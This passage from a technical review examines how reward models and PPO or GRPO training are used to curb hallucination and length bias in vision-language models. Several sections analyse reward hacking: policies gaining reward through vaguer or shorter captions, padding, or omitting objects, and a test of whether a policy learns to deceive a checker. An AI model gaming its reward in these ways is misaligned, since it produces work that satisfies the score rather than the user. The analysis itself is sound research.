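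With reweighting, average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy within datasets fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. The gap between pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong narrowed in all six transfers. Smaller versions of InternVL2 gained less across datasets, 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion.

Li and colleagues then used the reward models to select answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. The benchmarks were LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet (which tests skills such as recognition, reading text and applying knowledge) and the version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also sees the image.

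| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

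Reweighting improved every result, but the clearest gains were on LLaVA-Bench, which doesn't count hallucinations separately. On MMHal-Bench the gains were 0.04, 0.28 and 0.06. Only the second exceeds the likely standard error of about 0.2, and the average score also depends on informativeness. All three standard reward models also raised the MMHal-Bench score over no selection, so a reward model with a strong text shortcut can still favor better answers among samples from an unchanged model.

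PPO is a harder test of a reward model than picking the best of 64 answers, which moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 3.2 and can only return answers the vision-language model already writes. Li and colleagues report the encouraging result that the reweighted models held up better as the number of candidates grew, but they didn't train a policy that could learn to exploit the remaining weaknesses.

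### Style, generic content and confidence

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give experimental evidence in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a multimodal reward model can favor style over accuracy. They trained a single linear layer on the internal features of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. In one experiment, people wrote the preferred captions and the policy wrote the rejected ones for the same images. The resulting reward model got only 36 percent of pairs right on Multimodal RewardBench, a general benchmark where guessing gives 50 percent. When it chose among a policy's sampled captions, it favored the more hallucinated ones in every setting tested.

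Li, Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned all of those differences. They propose instead making rejected captions by small edits, such as changing a red fence to blue, which leave length and style unchanged. The linear layer learned more from these pairs than from the same number of pairs in the RLAIF-V preference data. But two reward models trained on different halves of the edited captions differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, despite similar benchmark accuracy. Overall accuracy on preference pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will treat an invented object.

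The closest measurements for generic content are of judge models, which write out a verdict instead of producing a trained score. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) added redundant sentences to 200 answers without changing their meaning, then asked five vision-language judges to compare the original and padded versions. Some judges strongly preferred the padded versions.

In another test, 26 models graded answers after the image was replaced with a black rectangle. On average, they lowered their scores by 29 percent of the possible drop, and by 52 percent when the replacement was an unrelated image. Training a model specifically to judge didn't solve the problem. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which had such training, lowered its scores by only 15 and 25 percent. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 91 and 96 percent.

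*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* separates length from informativeness, meaning explanations, facts and context beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 59 points more often when people preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. Equalizing the answers' lengths reduced this gap only to 45 points. GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, which may inflate its gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap, of 41 points before lengths were equalized and 34 after. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by one point on the same benchmark and by three on *VL-RewardBench* (2024), whose pairs are balanced for length.

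Evidence on formatting and confident tone comes from text-only reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as features that can affect a reward model's scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of confidence by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when only the correct answer was hedged.

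A similar bias in a vision-language reward model would discourage the policy from admitting that a detail is too unclear to make out. So far, the evidence of confident tone in these models is sample answers, such as LLaVA-RLHF's claim that a sign named the airport, which can't show what the reward model preferred.

### Length bias in newer text-only reward models

Fein and colleagues also checked whether reward models still score longer answers higher after several years of attempts to correct this bias. For school mathematics problems, they prepared wrong answers of about 184 words, correct answers of about 171 words, and padded versions of the correct answers of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

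Answer length affected the scores of all five reward models. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias: they were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by removing the direction in the model's internal features that separates padded from concise answers. Across 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics problems.

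These results are all text-only, so they don't measure the size of the bias in a reward model for images, but they do show that a correction can overshoot. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when a reward model relies on several correlated surface features, correcting one can shift the optimization pressure to the others. The multimodal reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* may have this problem, since balancing the pairs for length left most of the text-only models' accuracy intact.

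## InternLM-XComposer2.5-Chat: removing length from the reward model's training pairs

LLaVA-RLHF applies its length penalty during PPO, to each answer the policy writes. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, instead dropped certain preference pairs before training the reward model. They then used PPO to train a chat model, IXC-2.5-Chat. For comparison, they trained a second policy with a reward model that had learned from the unfiltered pairs. The second policy wrote longer answers and scored higher on all four open-ended benchmarks, but they released IXC-2.5-Chat. They report no hallucination benchmark for either policy.

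### A reward model for images, video and text

The project builds on IXC-2.5, a vision-language model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Zang and colleagues made the 7B reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, by replacing IXC-2.5's last layer with one that averages the internal features of all tokens and converts the average into a score. They froze the image encoder and its connection to the language model, and trained the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss. As in LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model probably shares many of the policy's visual errors.

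The training data is much broader than LLaVA-RLHF's. Public preference datasets cover text-only instructions, safety and conversations about images. Zang and colleagues added new pairs on general images, documents, charts, mathematics and video. The preferred answer in each new pair comes from existing fine-tuning data, and IXC-2.5 generated the rejected one. For general and text-heavy images, GPT-4o confirmed that the rejected answer was worse, while programs checked answers on mathematics and instruction following. Because the two answers come from different sources, these pairs may allow the same kind of wording shortcut that Li and colleagues found in other datasets.

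### Dropping pairs instead of charging for tokens

The filter removes a pair if the ratio of the preferred answer's length to the rejected one's is too high. Zang and colleagues don't give the threshold, and the filter's effect depends on it. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in 60 of 100 pairs, about the share in VLFeedback, one of their sources. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would learn to score the longer one 0.41 points higher. If the filter drops 20 of the 60, the remaining pairs split evenly and the model would score both answers the same. If it drops 30, the shorter answer is preferred in 40 of the remaining 70 pairs and would score 0.29 points higher.

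The filter also removes pairs only when the much longer answer won. If Zang and colleagues applied it to all their data, then in every remaining pair with a large difference in length, the longer answer is the rejected one. A reward model could learn from this that very long answers are always bad.

The released reward model still seems to have some bias toward longer answers. When it picked the best of four answers from IXC-2.5-Chat, the average length rose slightly, from 274 to 283 tokens. Its results on RM-Bench, a text-only test of reward models, also suggest a bias toward detail or formatting. It correctly ranked 87.5 percent of the easy pairs, in which the better answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted, but only 47.4 percent of the hard pairs, in which the worse answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted. A text-only reward model from the same family, InternLM2-7B-Reward,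 had almost the same gap.

Unlike a length penalty, filtering changes what the reward model learns, so PPO needs no length coefficient and a long answer can still score well if its content is good. But the designers must retrain the reward model to adjust the correction, whereas they can change a penalty between PPO runs. Filtering also discards pairs in which the longer answer won because it was more complete or accurate.

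*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) offers some text-only evidence for correcting the reward model itself. It added a regularization term to the reward model's training to weaken the influence of misleading cues such as length. PPO policies trained with this reward model did better than policies trained with a plain reward model and a length penalty. The evidence supports filtering only indirectly, because regularization changes the loss but not the training pairs.

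### The PPO run

Zang and colleagues took the PPO prompts from the preference data and weighted them toward open-ended chat and instruction following. They included some prompts on documents, mathematics and video so that the model would keep its other abilities. They initialized the value model from IXC-2.5-Reward, so it started with any length bias that the filter had not removed.

The paper describes the policy as staying close to IXC-2.5, but its equations contain no KL penalty. Its version of PPO's limit on updates compares each token's probability with its probability under IXC-2.5, whereas standard PPO compares it with the probability under the recent policy that generated the batch. This may be loose notation. Taken literally, the limit would remove the incentive to push a token's probability more than 20 percent away from its starting value.

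Zang and colleagues also use different advantage settings from LLaVA-RLHF, with $\gamma$ set to 0.99 and $\lambda$ (which they call $\beta$) to 0.95. If the reward arrives after the last token, its direct weight in a token's advantage is multiplied by about 0.94 for every token in between, which leaves 5 percent for a token 50 places before the end. The advantages of earlier tokens therefore depend mostly on the value model's predictions.

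A discount below 1 also creates a length incentive. A reward that arrives 25 tokens later counts for $0.99^{25}$, or 78 percent, of its value. If an answer would score 2.0 now, adding 25 tokens increases the discounted reward only if the score rises above 2.57. The incentive reverses when scores are negative. Delaying a score of −2.0 by 25 tokens reduces the penalty to 1.56, so a longer answer can receive a higher discounted reward even if it is slightly worse. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so training doesn't determine whether the scores are positive or negative. Two reward models trained on different pairs could differ in the sign of their scores, which might affect answer length independently of any learned preference for it.

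### Gains over the SFT model

Judge models grade the first four benchmarks in the table. The other nine require a multiple-choice or short answer, which a program checks by matching text. MM-MT has its own scale, with values below 10.

| Benchmark | Tests | IXC-2.5 (SFT) | IXC-2.5-Chat (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision | Chat, with prompts from users | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| MIA-Bench | Instruction following | 80.4 | 84.0 |
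| MM-MT | Instruction following | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| MM-Vet v2 | Complex open-ended tasks | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| MMBench v1.1 | General knowledge | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| MMMU | General knowledge | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| MMStar | General knowledge | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| MathVista | Mathematics | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| MathVision | Mathematics | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in images | 78.2 | 81.3 |
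| ChartQA | Reading charts | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 69.0 | 70.0 |

PPO improved all four judged scores and nearly doubled the WildVision score. On the other nine benchmarks, five scores rose and four fell, for an average gain of 0.7 points. Zang and colleagues conclude that PPO improved conversation without harming other abilities. The results fit that conclusion, but a policy that presents the same knowledge at greater length could equally produce large gains from judges and little change on short answers.

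The WildVision benchmark may also have favored this policy in particular, because the reward model was trained partly on WildVision-Battle, a preference dataset from the same project.

Zang and colleagues don't report an average answer length for IXC-2.5, so we don't know how much length contributed to these gains. They print both models' answers to a request to make a room look more professional. IXC-2.5 gives eight suggestions in about 290 words, and IXC-2.5-Chat gives nine groups of suggestions in about 380. Some of the longer answer's advice is specific, such as moving the printer away from the bookshelves. Other suggestions would suit almost any room, such as plants, dusting and, "if the floor is bare", a rug. Zang and colleagues chose the example to show more comprehensive answers, so it may not be typical.

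### The longer policy scored higher

Zang and colleagues write in the main text that removing the length constraint improved the PPO policy. The ablation in their appendix shows that the improvement was in benchmark scores, and that they kept the constraint for the released model. The table also includes their separate result for picking the best of four answers. They measured the average lengths on WildVision.

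| Version | Mean tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unfiltered pairs | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| PPO, filtered pairs (released) | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Released model, best of four answers | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

Without the filter, answers were 32 percent longer and every score was higher. On WildVision the difference was 1.6 points, which is small next to PPO's 37-point gain over the SFT model. The difference was larger relative to PPO's gain on MIA-Bench, where PPO gained 3.6 points with the filter and 6.6 without it.

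Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the way the benchmarks are judged. The grading instructions don't penalize length, and judge models such as GPT-4 tend to favor longer answers even when the extra detail makes them worse for the user. The team kept the filter because they prioritized user experience over benchmark scores. The decision is reasonable, but they report no user ratings of the two versions to support it.

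In the ablation, the filter shortened answers and lowered scores, but the shorter answers may not have caused the lower scores. The unfiltered reward model may have learned something useful about complete answers from the discarded pairs. Dropping the same number of pairs at random would test this, and comparing the two policies on answers of similar length would test the judges' role. Each version also appears to come from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

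The best-of-four result shows that high scores don't require such long answers. The selected answers, at 283 tokens, scored higher than the unfiltered policy's on three benchmarks and slightly lower on the fourth. Zang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model selects for quality. But GPT-4o helped label the reward model's training pairs, and similar models grade the benchmarks, so the reward model may also have learned to favor a style that such models score highly.

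### Do judges of visual answers favor length?

Earlier studies of vision-language judges found little length bias. *MLLM-Bench* (2023) plotted GPT-4V's preferences against the difference in length between two answers and called the effect negligible. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024) compared answer lengths across the scores given by GPT-4V and by its own judge model, and found no indiscriminate preference for long answers. Neither study tested answers from a policy trained with PPO against a reward model. Those answers may contain more of the kind of extra text that raises judges' ratings.

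*Lost in Translation* (2026) found that length bias varies by judge model and benchmark. Open judge models generally showed more of it on MM-OpenCQA than on a multilingual version of VL-RewardBench. Among the closed models, GPT-5 had the least and GPT-5-Mini the most.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that judges favor informative answers even at equal length, and that this preference can mislead them. In one benchmark, where the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of pairs, judges chose correctly in more than 65 percent of all pairs. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A policy could exploit such judges by adding plausible details, whereas repetition might not raise its reward.

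Zang and colleagues call for visual benchmarks to correct for length, as some text benchmarks already do. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that a length correction to AlpacaEval, a text-only benchmark, raised its agreement with human votes in a public chat arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena-Hard-v2, another text benchmark, makes its correction after the judge has finished, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains. It fits the judge's verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model that includes a term for relative length. In simplified form,

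$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + c\,\ell_{AB}\big),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\ell_{AB}$ is the normalized difference in answer length and $c$ measures how much length influences the verdicts. Comparing $s_A$ with $s_B$ then estimates which model would win at equal length. The same calculation would work on pairwise verdicts about images, without new answers or a new judge. If longer answers really are better, however, the length term can absorb some of that quality too.

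### Hallucination

Zang and colleagues tested how well the reward model recognizes hallucinations, but not how often the chat model produces them. On VL-RewardBench, IXC-2.5-Reward ranked 84.7 percent of general pairs correctly, but only 62.5 percent of hallucination pairs. GPT-4o scored 67.6 percent on the hallucination pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5 percent. The reward model's headline score of 70.0 percent is the average of three category scores, raised substantially by the general one. Over all pairs it scored 65.8 percent, level with GPT-4o and below Gemini's 67.2 percent.

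Part of the lead on general pairs comes from the scoring format. Judge models that write out a verdict often call these pairs ties, while a reward model that scores each answer numerically almost never does. Even so, the results suggest that PPO had a better signal for general quality than for faithfulness to the image.

The reward model catches some errors. Zang and colleagues used low scores to find faulty examples in existing training data. One example they show is a description of a city skyline that scored −5.82, in which human experts identified a hallucination. Their three other examples have more obvious faults, with text unrelated to the image or video in two and an empty question and answer in the third. These examples don't show how PPO changed the policy's own descriptions.

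The two policies in the ablation would suit a hallucination test well because their responses differ in length and, as far as the paper describes, their training differs only in the filtering of the reward model's data.

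## FGAIF and MOCHa: PPO with rewards aimed at hallucination itself

Removing a reward model's preference for long answers doesn't teach it to recognize false ones. Other projects give PPO a reward for avoiding hallucination. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) trained three detectors to score each part of an answer. The resulting policy hallucinated in 36 percent of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 68 percent for the 7B LLaVA-RLHF. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) rewarded captions for not contradicting human-written ones. A policy can also raise either reward by making fewer or vaguer claims.

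### Scoring each sub-sentence

FGAIF (Fine-Grained AI Feedback) uses the same model sizes as the smaller LLaVA-RLHF, with a 7B LLaVA policy and 13B reward models. Before PPO, its policy has the same MMHal-Bench results as LLaVA-SFT+, so the two projects apparently started from the same model. No human labels the answers. The procedure is as follows:

1. The starting model describes 3,500 COCO images in detail, and a program splits each description into sub-sentences.
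2. ChatGPT breaks each sub-sentence into atomic facts, the smallest separate claims. A sub-sentence about a cat lying on a red couch yields two objects (cat, couch), one attribute (the couch is red) and one relation (the cat is lying on the couch).
3. LLaVA-1.5 looks at the image and judges whether each fact is consistent with it.
4. For each of the three types, the sub-sentence gets the label 1 if any fact of that type is false, 0 if all are true, and 2 if it contains no fact of that type.
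5. Three reward models, one per type, learn to predict these labels.
6. PPO trains the policy on descriptions of 14,000 images, with a reward at the end of each sub-sentence.

LLaVA-1.5 also hallucinates, though Jing and Du argue that it errs less when checking a single fact than when writing a description. It is also closely related to the policy, so it may confirm some of the policy's visual mistakes.

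The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\sum_{l\in\{o,a,r\}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[t=T_i]\;w_l\,r_l^{\,i},$$

where $K$ is the number of sub-sentences, $T_i$ the last token of sub-sentence $i$, $r_l^{\,i}$ the output of the detector for objects, attributes or relations, and $w_l$ the weight of that detector.

The following example shows how this differs from giving the whole answer one score. Suppose an answer has three sentences and the second contains a hallucination, which lowers the reward by one point. The value model assigns each sentence a 20 percent chance of a penalty, whether or not it contains a hallucination. The table gives each sentence's advantage without discounting.

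| Reward | Sentence 1 (true) | Sentence 2 (invented) | Sentence 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score at the end, $\lambda=1$ | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| After each sentence, $\lambda=1$ | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| After each sentence, $\lambda=0$ | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

With a reward after each sentence, the third sentence isn't blamed for a penalty that came before it. The first sentence still shares the blame when $\lambda=1$, because its advantage includes all later penalties. Jing and Du say their PPO training follows LLaVA-RLHF's, which would mean $\lambda=1$.

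### FGAIF compared with LLaVA-RLHF

The table compares the 7B models. FaithScore, the one new measure, also splits answers into atomic facts and checks them against the image.

| Measure | Before PPO | LLaVA-RLHF | FGAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | 1.76 | 2.04 | 3.09 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 67% | 68% | 36% |
| POPE (F1) | 81.0 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| CHAIR, absent objects among those mentioned | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
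| CHAIR, captions with an absent object | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| FaithScore, by fact | 89.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| FaithScore, by sentence | 72.8 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench | not reported | 94.1 | 100.1 |
| Average caption length | not reported | 58.8 | 60.2 |

The strongest result is on MMHal-Bench, where FGAIF hallucinated in about 35 of the 96 answers and LLaVA-RLHF in 65, a difference of more than four standard errors. If we split the scores as before, about 90 of FGAIF's 100 extra points came from avoiding hallucination and only 10 from informativeness, unlike LLaVA-RLHF's gain from PPO.

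One baseline's results are a reason to be cautious about the benchmark. MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, scores 3.39 in the same comparison and hallucinates in only 24 percent of its answers, which is better than FGAIF. Yet its FaithScore of 63.9 is the lowest of the models tested. Either its answers to short questions are much more faithful than its captions, or something else about those answers raises the text-only judge's scores.

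On LLaVA-Bench, FGAIF improved on LLaVA-RLHF mostly in detailed description, where it scored 93.6 against 79.0. Their complex reasoning scores were almost equal, at 110.0 and 109.5. A policy that had only learned to expand on general knowledge would be more likely to improve mostly in complex reasoning.

The POPE gain is less impressive than it looks, because FGAIF also invented objects more often. Its average accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than LLaVA-RLHF's, while the share of "yes" answers rose from 41.8 to 48.3 percent. These figures imply that FGAIF said "yes" for 82 percent of the objects that were present, up from 75 percent, but also for 15 percent of those that were absent, up from 9 percent. On the adversarial questions, its accuracy was 1.1 points lower, which contradicts Jing and Du's statement that it beats the 7B LLaVA-RLHF on every metric.

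The CHAIR and FaithScore results come from very short captions. Jing and Du report average lengths of 60.2 for FGAIF and 121.0 for the 13B LLaVA, without giving the unit. The unit is almost certainly characters, because the two sample captions they print from each model have 55 and 68 characters for FGAIF and 120 and 116 for LLaVA. FGAIF's captions would then average about a dozen words, although it was trained on detailed descriptions. With 1,000 images, the difference between 6.2 and 7.0 percent could be due to chance. FaithScore isn't an independent test, because FGAIF's training labels come from much the same method of extracting and checking facts.

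The 13B version of LLaVA-RLHF produced outputs averaging 414 characters, seven times as long as those of the 7B version. Two models trained with the same recipe can therefore differ greatly in verbosity.

### Which parts of FGAIF mattered

Jing and Du removed each detector in turn. With all three, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 36 percent. It rose to 56 percent without the object detector, 45 percent without the attribute detector and 44 percent without the relation detector. CHAIR and FaithScore also worsened, but by much less.

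FGAIF also tests a single reward model in place of the three detectors, trained on AI-labeled data and used as in LLaVA-RLHF. The policy trained with it hallucinated in 60 percent of its answers, only slightly less than the 67 percent before PPO. Replacing human labels with AI labels therefore can't explain most of FGAIF's improvement. The full system differs from this version in two ways, because it scores sub-sentences and separates types of error. Applying a single detector to each sub-sentence would show which difference matters more. Each result appears to come from one training run.

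### Does it pay to say less?

Label 2 marks a sub-sentence without a fact of the relevant type. Jing and Du define it for training the detectors but don't explain how it enters the PPO reward. If the code inserts the label number into the formula, a missing fact receives twice the penalty of a false one. If the code penalizes only label 1, a missing fact receives no penalty. The table shows both possibilities with all weights set to 1.

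| Sub-sentence | Labels (object, attribute, relation) | Reward if label numbers count | Reward if only label 1 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red mug stands on the desk (all true) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A red mug stands on the desk (the mug is blue) | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A red mug stands on the desk (there is no mug) | 1, 1, 1 | −3 | −3 |
| There is a mug (true) | 0, 2, 2 | −4 | 0 |
| The scene feels cozy | 2, 2, 2 | −6 | 0 |

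Using the label numbers would penalize a plain true statement more than a complete invention. The policy would learn to fill every sub-sentence with attributes and relations, whether or not they appeared in the image. That is hard to reconcile with the large drop in hallucination on MMHal-Bench, so the code probably gives label 2 no penalty or a separate value. The released code should show how label 2 is scored.

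If only label 1 counts, the highest possible reward is zero. An accurate, detailed description and a remark about a cozy scene both earn zero. Jing and Du instruct ChatGPT not to treat atmosphere as an object, so generic remarks about it carry no risk, while any checkable claim might lower the reward.

Stopping early can raise the reward for the same reason. Suppose each sub-sentence has a 20 percent chance of a one-point penalty. Leaving out five of them avoids one point of penalty on average. If the starting model would stop that early in one answer out of a hundred, always stopping there adds a KL penalty of $0.1\times\ln(100)$, or 0.46 points, with LLaVA-RLHF's KL coefficient of 0.1. The policy gains about half a point overall without perceiving images more accurately.

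The labels also leave a smaller loophole. A sub-sentence gets the same object label whether it contains one invented object or five, so a policy could reduce its total penalty by listing all its guesses in one sub-sentence.

FGAIF's outputs show little sign of having become vaguer. Its scores for detailed description and its informativeness points on MMHal-Bench both rose. But training was brief, at roughly 110 batches with a low learning rate, and a longer run might have taught the policy to gain reward by being vague. Jing and Du don't report recall, which would show whether the policy had stopped mentioning objects visible in the image.

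Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, did measure recall, and found a severe version of the problem. They trained InstructBLIP with PPO and a KL penalty, using rewards that a program computed from COCO's object labels. One reward was precision, the share of mentioned objects that were in the image. The other, called the Object Consistency Score, was the F1 score for mentioned objects:

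$$\text{OCS}=\frac{2\,P\,R}{P+R}.$$

If an image contains five objects and the caption names one of them, its precision is 1 but its OCS is 0.33. A caption that names four of the five and invents a fifth scores 0.8 on both. The precision reward therefore favors the first caption, while the OCS favors the second.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
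| Precision only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The precision-only policy has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but it leaves out four-fifths of the objects. The policy learned this shortcut while PPO trained only a small set of vectors placed before the prompt and the rest of the policy stayed frozen. The reward applied to whole captions, so the run doesn't reproduce FGAIF, but both rewards penalize false claims and give nothing for completeness. Captions can also shrink under broader rewards, as *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) observed with single overall scores.

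The OCS fixes the problem for objects on COCO's list, though the same labels supplied both the reward and the test, and each model was trained only once. It doesn't count other kinds of text. Captions became shorter, averaging 81 tokens instead of 110, but the trained model still wrote some generic phrases that don't change the score. In one sample, parked cars are "adding to the vibrant atmosphere" of a street, and in another, snow gives a scene "a serene and focused atmosphere".

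### MOCHa: fidelity, adequacy and the KL penalty

Ben-Kish and colleagues had anticipated the trade-off in MOCHa, their method for training image captioners with PPO. Its reward for a caption $\hat{c}$ of image $i$, given a human-written reference $c$, is

$$r=\alpha\,\big(1-2p(\hat{c},c)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,r_a(\hat{c},c)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{c}\mid i)}{\pi_0(\hat{c}\mid i)}.$$

The first term measures fidelity. A language model trained to compare sentences estimates $p$, the probability that the caption contradicts a reference, averaged over all references for the image. The second term measures adequacy, meaning whether the caption has enough detail. It uses BERTScore, which rates how close two texts are in meaning. The third term is the KL penalty, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5.

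A vague caption scores well on the fidelity term because it contradicts almost nothing. If a specific caption has a 25 percent chance of contradicting the reference and a vague one has a 2 percent chance, the vague caption gains 0.23 points from the fidelity term. Its total is higher unless its adequacy score is at least 0.46 lower. The fidelity term can also fail to penalize invented details. For example, a caption that adds a dog to a park scene doesn't contradict a reference that doesn't mention dogs.

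With all three terms, the improvements were small but consistent. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured them partly with OpenCHAIR, their own benchmark of about 5,000 generated images with some 2,400 types of object, compared with CHAIR's 80. These are the results for two of the four captioners they trained:

| Model | OpenCHAIR, absent objects | CHAIR, captions with an absent object | Average contradiction probability | CIDEr (similarity to human captions) |
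|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 19.2% | 3.5% | 0.244 | 138.4 |
| BLIP-Large with MOCHa | 18.3% | 3.1% | 0.206 | 139.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 17.0% | 2.6% | 0.207 | 144.3 |
| BLIP-2 with MOCHa | 16.6% | 2.3% | 0.199 | 144.3 |

The contradiction probability, which PPO optimized directly, fell by 16 percent for BLIP-Large, while the OpenCHAIR rate fell by only 5 percent. Ben-Kish and colleagues point out that the model gets many easy objects right both before and after training. On images where BLIP-Large hallucinated before or after training, the OpenCHAIR rate fell by 7 points.

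Removing the fidelity term led to more hallucinations, and removing the adequacy term led to captions without enough detail. Removing the KL penalty had a similar effect to removing adequacy, even though the adequacy term was still in the reward. The contradiction probability improved, but CIDEr and other measures of caption quality got worse. Two samples from BLIP-Large show how the captions changed:

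| Image | Before PPO | PPO without the KL penalty | PPO with all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still life | "a painting of oranges and a silver pitcher on a table" | "a painting of some items" | "a painting of a pitcher, oranges, and a candle on a table" |
| Giraffe | "two giraffes eating leaves from a tree" | "some giraffes in the field" | "a giraffe eating leaves from a tree in a field" |

The human caption of the still life mentions oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher. "Some items" is true but gives almost no information. The vague giraffe caption may be false, since its human caption describes one giraffe with other wildlife.

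Ben-Kish and colleagues suggest that without the KL penalty, the policy over-optimized fidelity, the easiest reward term to satisfy. If the penalty acts mainly like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found in text-only models, ending the unpenalized run sooner might also have produced better captions. Ben-Kish and colleagues don't report captions or scores from different points in that run.

MOCHa depends on human reference captions and was built for short captions, with a 40-token limit in training, which makes it hard to compare with a chat model. When Ben-Kish and colleagues tested LLaVA-RLHF on 100 OpenCHAIR images, they asked for a brief description but had to cut its answers to one sentence because it tended to continue with long paragraphs of subjective commentary. BLIP with MOCHa hallucinated less in that test, but the two systems have different base models, so the result doesn't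 show which reward works better.

### PERCEVAL and its reward-hacking test

A more recent method corrects even smaller pieces of text. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a checker called PERCEVAL that reads an answer alongside the image and lists the exact phrases that misdescribe it. They used it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model. GRPO samples several answers to each question and computes an answer's advantage $\hat{A}$ by comparing its reward with the group's average. PERCEVAL then lowers the advantage of the flagged tokens:

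$$\hat{A}'_t=\hat{A}-\alpha\,m_t\,|\hat{A}|,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the penalty, set to 0.1.

This correction is mild. If an answer has an advantage of +0.6, its flagged tokens get +0.54, so training still makes the invented phrase more probable. If the advantage is −0.6, they get −0.66. Because $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, a flag never turns a positive advantage into a negative one. FGAIF's penalty can, as the second sentence in the earlier example shows. But PERCEVAL gives the model less reason to say little, because its main training reward is for answering the question correctly, and a vague answer usually wouldn't earn it.

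Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with and without PERCEVAL. For the 3B model, PERCEVAL raised accuracy on V*, a test of finding small objects in large images, from 80.1 percent with plain GRPO to 83.3 percent, or six more correct answers out of 191. Most other benchmarks also improved, by up to about three points. A stronger penalty of 0.3 reduced V* accuracy to 78.5 percent, below plain GRPO. They attribute the drop to the harmless words inside flagged phrases, which receive the same penalty as the false ones.

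To test for reward hacking, they plotted the share of answers that PERCEVAL flagged during training. The share fell at first and then leveled off. They argue that a continuing fall would have meant the policy was learning to deceive the checker, so that the plateau indicates real improvement.

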